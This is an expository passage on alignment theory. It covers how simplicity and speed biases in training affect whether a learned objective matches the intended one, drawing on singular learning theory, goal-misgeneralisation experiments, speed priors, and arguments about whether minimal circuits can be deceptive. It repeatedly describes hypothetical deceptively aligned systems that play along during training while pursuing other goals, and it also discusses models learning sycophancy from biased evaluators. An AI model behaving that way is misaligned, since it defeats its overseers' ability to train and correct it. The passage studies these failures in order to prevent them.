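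Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks switch at the amount of data this calculation predicts. The task was to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also gave a clue, which was easier to learn than its shape but usually less reliable. With few training images the networks relied on colour, and with more they relied on shape.

In another version of the task, one column of pixels carried a watermark. The watermarks predicted the answer better than the shape did, but a network could use them only after memorising a large set of arbitrary patterns. The networks relied on shape with an intermediate amount of data and switched to the watermarks with more. A network that relies on watermarks can fail on images from a new source, so extra data made the networks first more robust and later less robust.

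To predict these switches, the researchers estimated L(p) for each clue. They trained networks on images in which only that clue carried information, and added up the networks' extra loss on new images before they learned the clue. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making the colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding watermark patterns made them switch to watermarks later. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

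This measures simplicity directly, but "simple" here means that the network learns the rule from few examples, so networks trained on few examples unsurprisingly use such rules. Stronger evidence comes from measurements of each clue on its own, which predicted how much data one clue needed to overtake another.

The watermark example also shows that the rule with the lowest training loss may not work elsewhere. Something similar can happen with objectives. The foraging birds scored higher with a goal other than their designer's because of limited memory or faulty models. For agents like these, more data of the same kind would favor that goal even more strongly.

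### When the cost of complexity grows too

The calculation above treats the length of a rule as fixed. In a neural network, a rule corresponds to a setting of many parameters, and its length depends on how precisely they must be specified. Small errors in the parameters matter more when they affect more examples.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive how the description length grows with the number of examples, n. If imprecise parameters add an average loss of ε per example, they add nε in total, so it makes sense to reduce ε to roughly 1/n but no further. The share of parameter settings that come within ε of the best fit shrinks approximately as ε^λ. Specifying a share f of the settings takes a message of length log(1/f), so when ε is about 1/n, the description length is about λ log n.

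These results come from singular learning theory, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In a conventional statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be much lower in a neural network, where many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In this theory, a solution with a low λ is simple because it occupies a broad region of similar settings.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to alignment. They consider an ideal Bayesian learner, which begins with some probability on every parameter setting and shifts it towards settings that fit the data. For a region U around a solution u, they give the formula

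−log Z_n(U) ≈ n·ℓ(u) + λ(u)·log n

Z_n(U) is the evidence for the region, which determines its share of the probability. The loss per example is ℓ(u), the logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out smaller terms. Now compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has a lower loss. If the difference in complexity is Δλ and the difference in loss is Δℓ, the learner prefers the simple solution as long as

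n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

With Δλ = 50 and Δℓ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 5,000 and the switch comes at about 54,500 examples. That is roughly eleven times as many as with a fixed penalty of 50, because log n is about 10.9 at that point. The switch is abrupt. At 50,000 examples the odds favour the simple solution by more than 10¹⁷ to 1, and at 60,000 they favour the accurate one by more than 10²¹ to 1.

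The loss difference depends on how often training includes distinguishing cases, in which the two solutions call for different behaviour. Suppose the simple solution loses one unit in each distinguishing case and does equally well everywhere else. With Δλ still at 50, the formula gives these switching points:

| Distinguishing cases as a share of examples | Examples before the switch | Distinguishing cases among them |
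|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,170 | 417 |
| 1% | 54,500 | 545 |
| 0.1% | 671,000 | 671 |
| 0.01% | 7.9 million | 794 |
| None | No switch | 0 |

If cases that distinguish the two objectives become a thousand times rarer, training needs almost two thousand times as many examples but less than twice as many distinguishing cases. Deliberately adding a few hundred such cases could therefore achieve as much as collecting millions of ordinary examples.

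If no cases distinguish the two solutions, more data makes matters slightly worse for the accurate one. Both have the same loss, but the penalty for the extra complexity keeps rising, so each doubling of the data multiplies the odds in favour of the simple solution by 2⁵⁰. This applies to the press-maximiser and the light-maximiser in the lamp example, and to a system with an unrelated goal as long as it judges correctly what training rewards.

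Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the problem can arise even if the data fully specify the intended behaviour. They imagine developers who train a model on a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, so that only the aligned behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss. With the amount of data the developers have, the model could still learn a shortcut that follows most of the specifications. They add that pruning a network or storing its parameters less precisely, as companies do to run models on phones, could make the problem worse because it gives up some performance for lower complexity.

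Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, but researchers can estimate it by perturbing the parameters and measuring how much the loss rises. Urdshals and colleagues found that Pythia language models with a higher estimated λ, among those with up to 6.9 billion parameters, were generally harder to compress. When compression meant storing each parameter in fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This supports λ as a measure of a whole network's complexity, but λ doesn't separate the complexity of a goal from that of everything else the network has learned.

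### Networks that begin with the simpler solution

Networks trained by gradient descent sometimes go through a similar progression, although gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of 16 input-output pairs. The pairs in each sequence followed one hidden linear formula, with some noise, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The formulas came from a fixed set, whose size the researchers varied.

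A network can solve this task by memorising the set of formulas and working out which one is in use. It can also use ridge regression, which estimates the formula from the pairs and works even for formulas outside the set. Memorising gives slightly better predictions in training because it rules out formulas that never occur there.

With very few formulas, the networks memorised them from the start. With 16 to 128 formulas, they first came close to ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their error on new formulas fell and later rose. With 362 or more, they learned ridge regression and kept to it until training ended.

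Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the trained networks to see whether complexity could explain this. The estimate for memorising rose with the number of formulas and overtook the estimate for ridge regression at about the point where networks began to take the detour. That fits the theory, since memorising is both simpler and more accurate before that point and so should win from the start. Two results fit less well. The estimate for memorising levelled off above 32 formulas, when it should have kept rising. Networks with 362 or more formulas also did not end up memorising, although the theory implies that memorising should always win eventually. They may have had too little training or capacity, or gradient descent may differ from the Bayesian learner in this respect.

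In this experiment, as with the watermarks, only the simpler solution worked outside the training data. Training longer made the networks more accurate on the formulas they had seen and less accurate on any others.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from reward. It replaces the loss with regret, which is how far an agent's average reward falls short of the highest possible. The same formula then gives the number of episodes at which the Bayesian learner switches from a simple policy to a better one, under conditions that hold, for instance, if actions have predictable effects and the network can represent an optimal policy.

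They then trained agents by gradient descent in an 11 × 11 grid, where a simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger one for getting there sooner. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner and passed through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

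At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose. Over 25 training runs, the estimate averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. It declined slowly during the third stage while the behaviour stayed the same, which suggests that training was finding simpler ways to implement a policy that already worked. With some other settings, the agents skipped the middle stage.

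If training had stopped during the second stage, the mouse would have run to the corner and missed most cheese that wasn't on its way. Elliott and colleagues point out that this could look like a failure of optimisation when it is actually the preferred solution for that amount of data. However, they measured the complexity of policies, and an agent can move up and left without internally representing a corner as its goal.

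### Can training rule out every shorter rival?

Hubinger and colleagues consider whether adversarial training, which looks for situations where a system goes wrong, could make the base objective the easiest one to reach. For every rival that is easier to reach, training would need a situation where the rival and the base objective disagree and the system has an incentive to follow the base objective. They argue that if an objective's length in bits alone determines how easily training reaches it, covering every rival becomes exponentially harder as the base objective gets longer. They conclude that this would be very difficult, though not impossible, for a complicated base objective.

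A base objective of 40 bits has up to about 1.1 trillion shorter alternatives, by the count used for the compression argument. Training may need far fewer situations than that, because one situation can rule out many alternatives. If each new situation eliminates half of those that remain, about 40 situations are enough. Training needs a trillion situations only if each one rules out a single alternative.

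A classic result in learning theory shows that random examples can eliminate most rivals quickly. Blumer and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also an efficient method for learning. In its standard form, the bound on the number of examples is

m = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

To prove this, suppose there are 2ᵏ candidates, one for each string of k bits. If a candidate gives the wrong answer in at least a fraction ε of situations, the chance that it gets m random examples all right is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such candidate gets them all right is therefore at most 2ᵏ·e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

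For k = 40 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 3,200 examples. With that many, there is at least a 99% chance that every surviving candidate is right in more than 99% of situations. For k = 400, there are 2³⁶⁰ times as many candidates, but the formula gives only about 28,200 examples. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the length of the objective.

The bound doesn't refute Hubinger and colleagues, because it permits rare errors. If it permits errors in one situation in a hundred, an objective that ignores mould in cellars would survive if one house in 500 had a mouldy cellar. Reducing the permitted error to one in a million raises the requirement from 3,200 examples to 32 million. Suppose a rival objective differs from the base objective only when 40 independent features coincide, each present in half of all houses. That happens in about one house in a trillion. Random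 sampling would probably need around a trillion houses to find one, but an adversary that knew which features to combine and could build such a house would need only one.

The guarantee also holds only for situations drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. If most situations in deployment were rare or absent in training, an objective that was right 99% of the time in training can be wrong most of the time in deployment.

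Even with enough data, finding the accurate objective may take a lot of computation. The theorem assumes a method that finds a short objective consistent with every example, and checking a trillion candidates one by one would be very slow. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the shortest objective that fits. The proof also assumes that a system is discarded after a single error. Gradient descent doesn't do this, so a system can keep a wrong objective that reduces its average score only slightly.

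### How rare can distinguishing cases be?

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation show what happens when an objective is wrong only in rare training situations. In this kind of failure, an agent stays competent in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the intended one. In the best-known early example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. Putting the coin elsewhere in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent this, and the researchers did not test smaller percentages.

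In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested smaller shares of distinguishing levels and proved two theorems about them. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops when the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If at most 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent can fail all of them and still meet this standard. The first theorem generalizes this by showing that an approximately optimal agent can pursue the proxy in every level if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the permitted shortfall. It does not establish how likely this is.

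The other theorem concerns agents trained on levels chosen by an adversary to maximise regret, the gap between the agent's score in a level and the best possible score there. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of the way, so maximising regret favours those levels even if the adversary has no information about the proxy. If training brings the worst-case regret to within 0.01 of the minimum, the agent's average score will be within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same space.

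In practice, an adversary has to find the distinguishing levels and estimate regret correctly. The researchers tested this in three kinds of maze: one where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and one where the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. The training levels had many more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. Most distinguishing levels had more keys than chests, so the mouse could waste time collecting keys it didn't need.

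With randomly drawn levels, training produced the intended behaviour only if distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. Regret-based training usually needed a smaller share. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. The most effective method kept a collection of high-regret levels, made small edits to them and calculated the best possible score in each level exactly. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

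A designer usually can't calculate the best possible score. When the same editing method estimated that score from the agent's best result so far, it did worse than random levels in the key maze. The mouse rarely achieved a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much better the mouse could have done. If the training levels included no distinguishing cases, the adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

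These experiments did not measure simplicity. Langosco and colleagues suggested that a bias towards simple solutions mainly explains their result, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave such biases out of their theory. The corner may be simpler to pursue than the cheese, but it could also be easier to reach during training, or the errors might reduce the reward too little to matter. The closest measurement of simplicity is Elliott and colleagues' estimate of λ in their open grid, which resembles the corner maze without its inner walls.

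Training for much longer in the dish maze made agents trained on random levels only slightly more robust. The Bayesian formula implies that any fixed difference in loss will eventually decide the outcome given enough data, whereas the first theorem sets the limit at the permitted shortfall, however many examples there are. The improvement in the dish maze is too small to show which account is right, but it suggests that raising the share of cases that distinguish the two objectives is more reliable than extending the same training.

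### Faulty feedback

All of this assumes that training scores the distinguishing cases correctly. If the scores contain errors, a preference for simple solutions can help or hurt, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, argue that a model may correct its developers' mistakes if the intended behaviour is the simplest fit to their feedback. They cite experiments by Collin Burns and colleagues, in which a strong language model trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some of that model's errors. Extra training on task-related text without answers made the strong model even better at recovering the truth. This suggests that a model adopts a correct rule more easily when it already has the relevant concepts.

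In a two-part message, wrong labels are more likely to change the learned rule if they follow a pattern. Suppose a model has a good rule that gives the right answer a probability of 99%, and it trains on a million examples, a few of which have wrong labels. Each wrong label adds about 6.6 bits to the message. Storing an exception for that label would take about 20 bits just to identify the example, so the message is shorter if the model keeps the good rule and treats the label as noise. But if the wrong labels all come from evaluators who like agreement, a single clause such as "agree with the user" can account for all of them. A 30-bit clause shortens the message once there are five such errors.

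In the first case, the learned objective is closer to what the developers wanted but less faithful to the base objective, which includes the errors. In the second, the model learns the errors as part of its goal, and more data with the same pattern makes this more likely.

Harris and colleagues try to separate the pattern from the goal by describing the evaluator to the model. Each training prompt describes the evaluator's faults, and prompts in use describe an evaluator without them. They tested this on a language model that had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, which had never occurred in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average. It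 accepted 47.9% without descriptions and 47.6% with descriptions that did not match the rewards.

Individual training runs varied widely around the average. The method worked well in six of nine runs, but in the other three the model stayed about as agreeable as it had been before training.

In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labeled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated judge rated 64.8% of its answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model, before any training on slanted answers, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

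Harris and colleagues assumed that the intended behaviour was simple for these models but did not measure how simple it was. The labels clearly changed what the models learned, but models that had merely learned to follow the labels would give the same results, whether or not the unbiased behaviour took fewer bits to describe than the biased one.

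## Does penalising computation bring the learned objective closer to the base objective?

Developers can rule out a rival objective by adding cases that distinguish it from the base objective. They could also change which systems training prefers among those that score equally well, for example with a speed penalty, which favours systems that use less computation when they act. Hubinger and colleagues call this penalty a "double-edged sword" because they expect it to make learned search less likely, but also to make any search that does develop more likely to pursue a proxy.

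### How much search does training favour?

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the options that remain, so ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. The base optimiser can do this optimisation in advance by tuning the system's responses, or the system can do it by searching when it acts. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so search adds nothing. Chess and Go have too many positions to prepare for, and the best programs of 2019 searched during play.

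Their model of this choice assumes N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy. The base optimiser has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a system that can do x bits of search, and divides the rest equally among the N kinds of situation. Training favours the x that maximises

(P − f(x)) / N + x

The model does not divide the last term by N because the system faces one situation at a time and can apply its whole search to each one.

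As an illustration, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = 100x². The best x is then N/200, up to a maximum of 10, at which point building the search uses all 10,000 bits.

| Kinds of situation | Bits of search when acting | Bits of preparation per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

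A speed penalty makes search less valuable. If training applies a penalty of t to each bit of search, the last term of the formula becomes (1 − t)·x. More varied environments need a heavier penalty to reduce search. With 1,000 kinds of situation, a penalty of 0.5 halves the search from 5 bits to 2.5. With 10,000 kinds, the system does the full 10 bits of search until the penalty exceeds 0.8. A penalty of 1 eliminates search in every environment.

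Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. The value of N depends on how finely one divides the environment, and real situations have a lot in common, so preparing for one often helps with others. In a brute-force search, each extra bit also doubles the computation, so a real penalty would discourage deep searches more than this flat one does. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) links variety to learning at runtime, arguing that an agent has to learn how to learn to solve tasks that nobody foresaw.

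### What happens to a system that still searches?

A system that pursues a proxy doesn't have to infer what serves the base objective, and a speed penalty makes this saving in computation more valuable. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training might then select a system with a proxy even if a system faithful to the base objective would do better without the penalty.

The invented example of a computing budget can illustrate this. As before, c units of planning produce a plan of quality 1 − exp(−c), the faithful agent first spends 1 unit on inference, and the proxy agent earns only 0.9 of what an equally good plan for the base objective would earn. This time there is no fixed budget. Each agent pays λ per unit of computation and uses whatever amount leaves it with the highest score after the charge:

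Faithful agent: 1 − 2λ − λ·ln(1/λ)

Proxy agent: 0.9 − λ − λ·ln(0.9/λ)

Training selects the faithful agent if λ, the penalty per unit of computation, is below about 0.09, and the proxy agent if λ is above that. At λ = 0.15, the faithful agent scores 0.85 on the base objective and the proxy agent scores 0.75, but the faithful agent uses about 2.9 units of computation and the proxy agent about 1.8. Subtracting the penalty leaves scores of 0.42 for the faithful agent and 0.48 for the proxy agent, so training selects the proxy agent.

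Training could also produce a system that doesn't search and instead follows fixed rules that need almost no computation. If the best rules score 0.5, they overtake the proxy agent at a λ of about 0.14. As the penalty rises, training would therefore favour the faithful agent first, then the proxy agent, then the rules. If the best rules score 0.7, they overtake the faithful agent at a λ of about 0.063, and the proxy agent never ranks first. A speed penalty is therefore more likely to produce a system that searches for ways to achieve a proxy if the task is hard to do well without search.

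### Would more data help?

The reader who had questioned the compression argument also compared penalties on program length and running time. The reader expected that if training always selected the shortest program that fit the data, and the data gradually expanded to include every situation that mattered, the system would eventually pursue the base objective. If training always selected the fastest program instead, the likely result would be a lookup table, which stores an answer for each training situation and behaves arbitrarily in new ones. More data would make the table reliable only in the situations that the data included.

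Hubinger broadly agreed that penalising description length works against pseudo-alignment and that penalising computation makes it more likely. He added that there were many caveats, and that selecting purely for short descriptions also seemed unsafe.

His 2022 post *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives a less extreme example. A system has to predict how spheres bounce around in a box, and in training most spheres collide only with their neighbours. The shortest program applies one rule to every pair of spheres, while a faster program checks only neighbouring pairs. With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs, but only 300 are neighbouring if each sphere has six neighbours. The faster program works until the spheres start to mix, and then it misses collisions. Training data with more mixing would prevent this. The error here concerns physics, but a proxy objective is a similar shortcut.

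### Combining speed and length

A penalty can also combine runtime with description length. A prior is the weight a learner gives each candidate before seeing any data. Ray Solomonoff's prior gives a program of |p| bits a weight of 2^(−|p|), no matter how long the program runs. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that this assigns high probability to some data that is extremely hard to compute, and proposed a "speed prior" instead. It follows a postulate, which he restated in *The New AI* (2003), that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time t is at most proportional to 1/t.

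Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a closely related prior:

S(x) = Σ over programs p that output x of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to produce x. The penalty on a program is |p| + log₂ t bits, so doubling its runtime adds as much to the penalty as lengthening it by one bit. Filan and colleagues prove that length counts twice as much in Schmidhuber's original version, so one extra bit adds as much as quadrupling the runtime.

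Speed priors penalise slowness only mildly. Under Filan and colleagues' version, a program that is 50 bits shorter than its rival but runs a million times slower has about a billion times the weight. Because length counts so heavily, such a prior does not simply favour lookup tables. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their prior learns any deterministic sequence that a reasonably fast program can generate, and that its number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. However, the prior takes too long to compute for anyone to use it directly.

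Other researchers define speed using minimal circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates with a fixed number of inputs and no loops, and the minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates. Counting gates measures the computation and also, in effect, the length of the description. It penalises lookup tables. A table with an answer for every 20-bit input has about a million entries. A program can read only the entry it needs, but a circuit must include gates for the whole table.

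If speed instead means the circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, a table is again penalised only lightly, because its depth grows only with the logarithm of its size. *Musings on the Speed Prior* leans towards counting gates, since this requires no separate choice of how to balance speed against simplicity. But Hubinger knows of no reason why the balance that results from counting gates would be the right one.

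### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

A speed penalty might still make deceptive alignment less likely, because a system that simply pursues the base objective doesn't need the computation that a deceptive system uses to reason about its training.

Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Open question* asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a deceptive system, which he called a daemon. He suspected that it could not. If a daemon reasons about whether it should predict well and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could go straight to that conclusion. The smaller circuit also could never decide otherwise. (The question concerns tasks that do not themselves call for deception. A circuit that has to predict a deceptive opponent's moves may need to contain a model of that opponent.)

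Christiano did not have a proof that the smallest circuit for a task contains no daemon. The obvious approach is to show how to turn any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one that works equally well. But the daemon's computation might be so thoroughly scrambled that no efficient procedure could separate out the useful part. He thought the question mattered mainly for the concepts that an answer might produce, because almost all realistic training also favours simplicity.

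In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues went further and conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a learned optimiser of any kind. By September, Hubinger had an argument that minimal circuits could be deceptive after all, which he published as *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*

The argument relies on the fact that the quickest model to find may not be the quickest to run. Suppose a circuit solves each new problem by finding a model and then running it. Model A takes 1,000,000 operations to find and 1,000 to run, while model B takes 10,000 to find and 5,000 to run. Finding and running A therefore takes 1,001,000 operations, compared with 15,000 for B, so a penalty on total computation favours the search that finds B. Hubinger expects the models that are quickest to find to be simple, and he considers simple models more likely to be deceptive because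 most very simple goals differ from the base objective.

The proof has five steps:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score works by searching for a policy and then running it. Each task might be to classify new images after seeing some labelled examples.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into a single large task. Each episode starts in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and stays there, with the same actions and rewards as before.
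4. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is the same as its average score on the original set. The smallest circuit that reaches the required score is therefore also the same.
5. In some episodes, that circuit finds and runs the deceptive policy. The combined task therefore has a minimal circuit that is deceptive.

One reader noticed that the proof does not depend on what deception is or on whether the circuit searches, so it would also work for any other property that a circuit might show on one task in a set. The conclusion is therefore only as strong as the assumption that a minimal circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive on one of them. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general and said that the details about search were there to make this assumption plausible.

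Another reader doubted that the fastest program would search at all. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly, but such a program would be faster. If a speed penalty removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also remove the search and leave only its result. A program for many tasks could identify the current task and run a stored policy for it.

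Hubinger replied that storing policies takes a larger circuit as the number of tasks grows. For example, if a learning algorithm takes ten million gates and each stored policy takes a thousand, a circuit that stores policies is smaller for fewer than 10,000 tasks and larger for more. He also expected something like gradient descent to beat a table of answers at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The reader accepted that a table would fail with unlimited inputs but still expected a combination of good heuristics to be faster than learning, and they did not settle the disagreement.

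Christiano later called Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but did not think it ruled out penalising computation. The search for a small circuit might be safe, and all the danger might come from a different kind of search inside the circuit. If developers had a safe search method that also performed well, they could reward the system for using the same method internally. For instance, people judging the system's forecasts could put more trust in those that come from models found by that method. Christiano thought it was unclear whether a speed penalty could work for both the developers' search and the system's internal one.

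*Musings on the Speed Prior* raises two further doubts. Any workable speed penalty must also favour short descriptions, and a faithful system may need a longer description than a deceptive one. A system with memory can also store its conclusion that it should behave well, so it doesn't have to repeat the reasoning. Hubinger still thought more pressure towards speed would probably make systems safer overall, but he doubted it could solve the problem alone and thought it might make them less capable.

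### Why don't inner searches inherit the penalty?

A combined penalty on length and runtime can favour an inner search. Suppose it is easy to check whether a program solves a certain task, and the best program has 30 bits and runs for 2¹⁰ steps. Under Filan and colleagues' prior, its penalty is 30 + 10 = 40 bits. A very short program could instead try all 2³⁰ programs of 30 bits for 2¹⁰ steps each. Brute force gains nothing here, because it takes 2⁴⁰ steps, for a penalty of 40 bits plus a little for the code that runs the search.

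A cleverer search might need to try only 2¹⁵ programs. It would take 2²⁵ steps and incur a penalty of about 25 bits, so the penalty favours it over storing the answer. The program that finally runs is then the first one the inner search finds, and that search need not favour the same programs as the original penalty. With Schmidhuber's original weighting, in which doubling the runtime adds only half as much to the penalty as an extra bit does, the penalty favours even the brute-force search over storing the answer.

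The loss in the loss function might seem to solve this problem, because a penalty there counts all of a network's computation, including that of any model the network finds internally. But the pressure on that model is weak. If a system tries n candidates before it settles on one, its total runtime is roughly

n·(g + r + s) + r*

where g, r and s are the costs of generating, running and scoring a candidate, and r* is the cost of running the chosen one to get the final answer. With 1,000 candidates that each take about as long to run as the chosen one, r* is less than a thousandth of the total. Making the chosen model twice as fast would hardly change the penalty.

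In 2022, a researcher working with Hubinger looked for a penalty that inner searches would also apply to the models they find, and reported that almost nothing had worked. One idea was to give the system an external tool for running and scoring candidates at a lower penalty, so that r* would make up more of the total. But the system would still be penalised for generating candidates, which favours models that are quick to generate and therefore probably simple. It might also disguise other computations as candidates to get the lower penalty.

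Another idea was to allow each gate in a circuit to send its output to only one place. The parts of such a circuit can't share any work, so the whole circuit is as small as possible only if every part is, and a penalty on the size of the whole also applies to each part. But the circuit has to recompute each intermediate result every time that result is used, and the researcher suspected that the restriction would rule out most generalisation.

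The researcher also considered having the system write out the program it finds, so that training could measure that program's speed directly. But if the system already knows the problem, it can solve it first and write a program that only returns the answer. That program would be extremely fast regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

### Maximum or average computation?

A speed penalty can apply to the maximum computation a system uses on any one task or to its average across the training tasks. Paul Colognese's 2022 post *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* favours penalising the average, because limiting the maximum leaves spare computation on easy tasks. Suppose nine tasks take 100 steps each and a tenth takes 1,000. An honest system has a maximum of 1,000 steps and an average of 190. A deceptive system that spends 50 extra steps on each easy task has the same maximum but an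 average of 235.

A penalty on average computation does little to prevent rare misbehaviour. If misbehaving takes 50 extra steps and the system does it on only one task in a million, its average rises by 0.00005 steps. Colognese notes that tests for deception during training could strengthen the penalty, because a deceptive system would need extra computation to evade them.

Although an average penalty discourages deception better than a maximum penalty, it may do more to encourage proxies. It penalises a faithful system on every task for inferring what serves the base objective, whereas a maximum penalty leaves the system free to make those inferences on any task easier than the hardest one.

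Colognese suggests several ways to penalise computation in neural networks. Developers could limit the maximum computation by training larger and larger networks until one performs well enough, but this wastes all the earlier training. It may also produce a network that generalises badly, because performance on new data often gets worse around the size at which networks can just fit the training data, then improves as they grow further. *Musings on the Speed Prior* suggests limiting depth instead of total size, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well.

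For an average penalty, developers could let a network run several times on the same task, using its earlier outputs as notes, and penalise the number of runs. They could also add output layers partway through the network and reward it for answering early. If the penalty is too strong, the network may answer before it has done enough computation for the task.

A penalty on the length of a language model's written reasoning is similar to a penalty on repeated runs of the model. It might remove plans to deceive, but it might also remove the step in which the model checks what the user wants. The average length of the reasoning would fall in both cases. To tell them apart, developers could train models with and without the penalty and compare them on tasks such as a programming problem in which the quickest way to pass the tests is not what the user asked for.

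## Does a simpler goal save more than the extra reasoning it requires?

A deceptive system whose only goal is to get gold coins has a short goal to store, but it needs extra reasoning to work out why it should act during training as if it pursued the base objective. If training favours both short descriptions and fast computation, whether it produces this system or one that does pursue the base objective depends on how many bits the shorter goal saves, how much computation the extra reasoning takes, and how training weighs bits against computation.

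*How likely is deceptive alignment?* explains the contrast with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to avoid hell. Jesus corresponds to a system that stores the whole base objective, Luther to one that stores a pointer to it, and Pascal to a deceptive system. Pascal's goal need not involve the Bible, so it can be as simple as the simplest long-term goal. Hubinger concludes that simplicity favours Pascal once the base objective is complicated enough. Speed favours the other two, because Pascal must first work out that avoiding hell requires following the Bible.

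### Can developers afford a preference for speed?

Hubinger sees some hope in favouring speed, but he doubts that a training process that did so strongly could produce competitive models. Developers build bigger models because extra computation improves performance. He thinks the extra computation helps by letting a model run a simpler but slower algorithm.

Hubinger's main evidence is that networks only just large enough to fit their training data perform poorly. In one translation experiment, the smallest language model that fit the data, which a developer favouring speed would have chosen, performed worst. His explanation is that real-world data tends to follow simple rules, which are not always quick to compute. However, Carlsmith cites Rohin Shah's observation that current models don't fit their training data, so results from networks that do may be a poor guide to them.

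Shavit disagreed with Hubinger in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022). Developers already have a reason to limit computation, because a model that uses twice as much computation per training episode completes half as many episodes on the same budget. Some pressure towards speed can also improve performance. Given the same time, a Go program that has learned good heuristics will usually beat one that reasons from first principles.

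### Three short programs

Shavit writes three designs as short programs. All three contain the same planning routine and the same general knowledge, including the knowledge that a world exists outside training. They differ in what else they store and what they work out afresh in each episode:

| Design | What it stores | What it works out in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A procedure for identifying a good proxy for the base objective | How to achieve the proxy |
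| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal, and a way to consider the current task together with the outside world | Why playing along serves its goal, what training rewards, and how to achieve it |
| Fast deceptive | Both the simple goal and the honest design's procedure, plus a test of whether training is over | The result of the test, and how to achieve whichever goal applies |

The fast deceptive design is longer than the honest one and also slightly slower, so neither preference favours it. The simple deceptive design is slower than the honest one but may be shorter. Suppose B is the number of bits in the honest design's procedure, S the number in the simplest goal, and J the number needed to join the current task to the outside world. The simple deceptive design takes F extra steps to find out what training rewards and D extra steps to decide to pursue it. If training treats one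 bit as equivalent to g steps, it favours the simple deceptive design when

g · (B − S − J) > F + D

For example, if B = 200, S = 20 and J = 30, the deceptive design saves 150 bits. If F = 40 and D = 10, that design takes 50 extra steps, so training favours it only if saving a bit counts for more than a third as much as saving a step.

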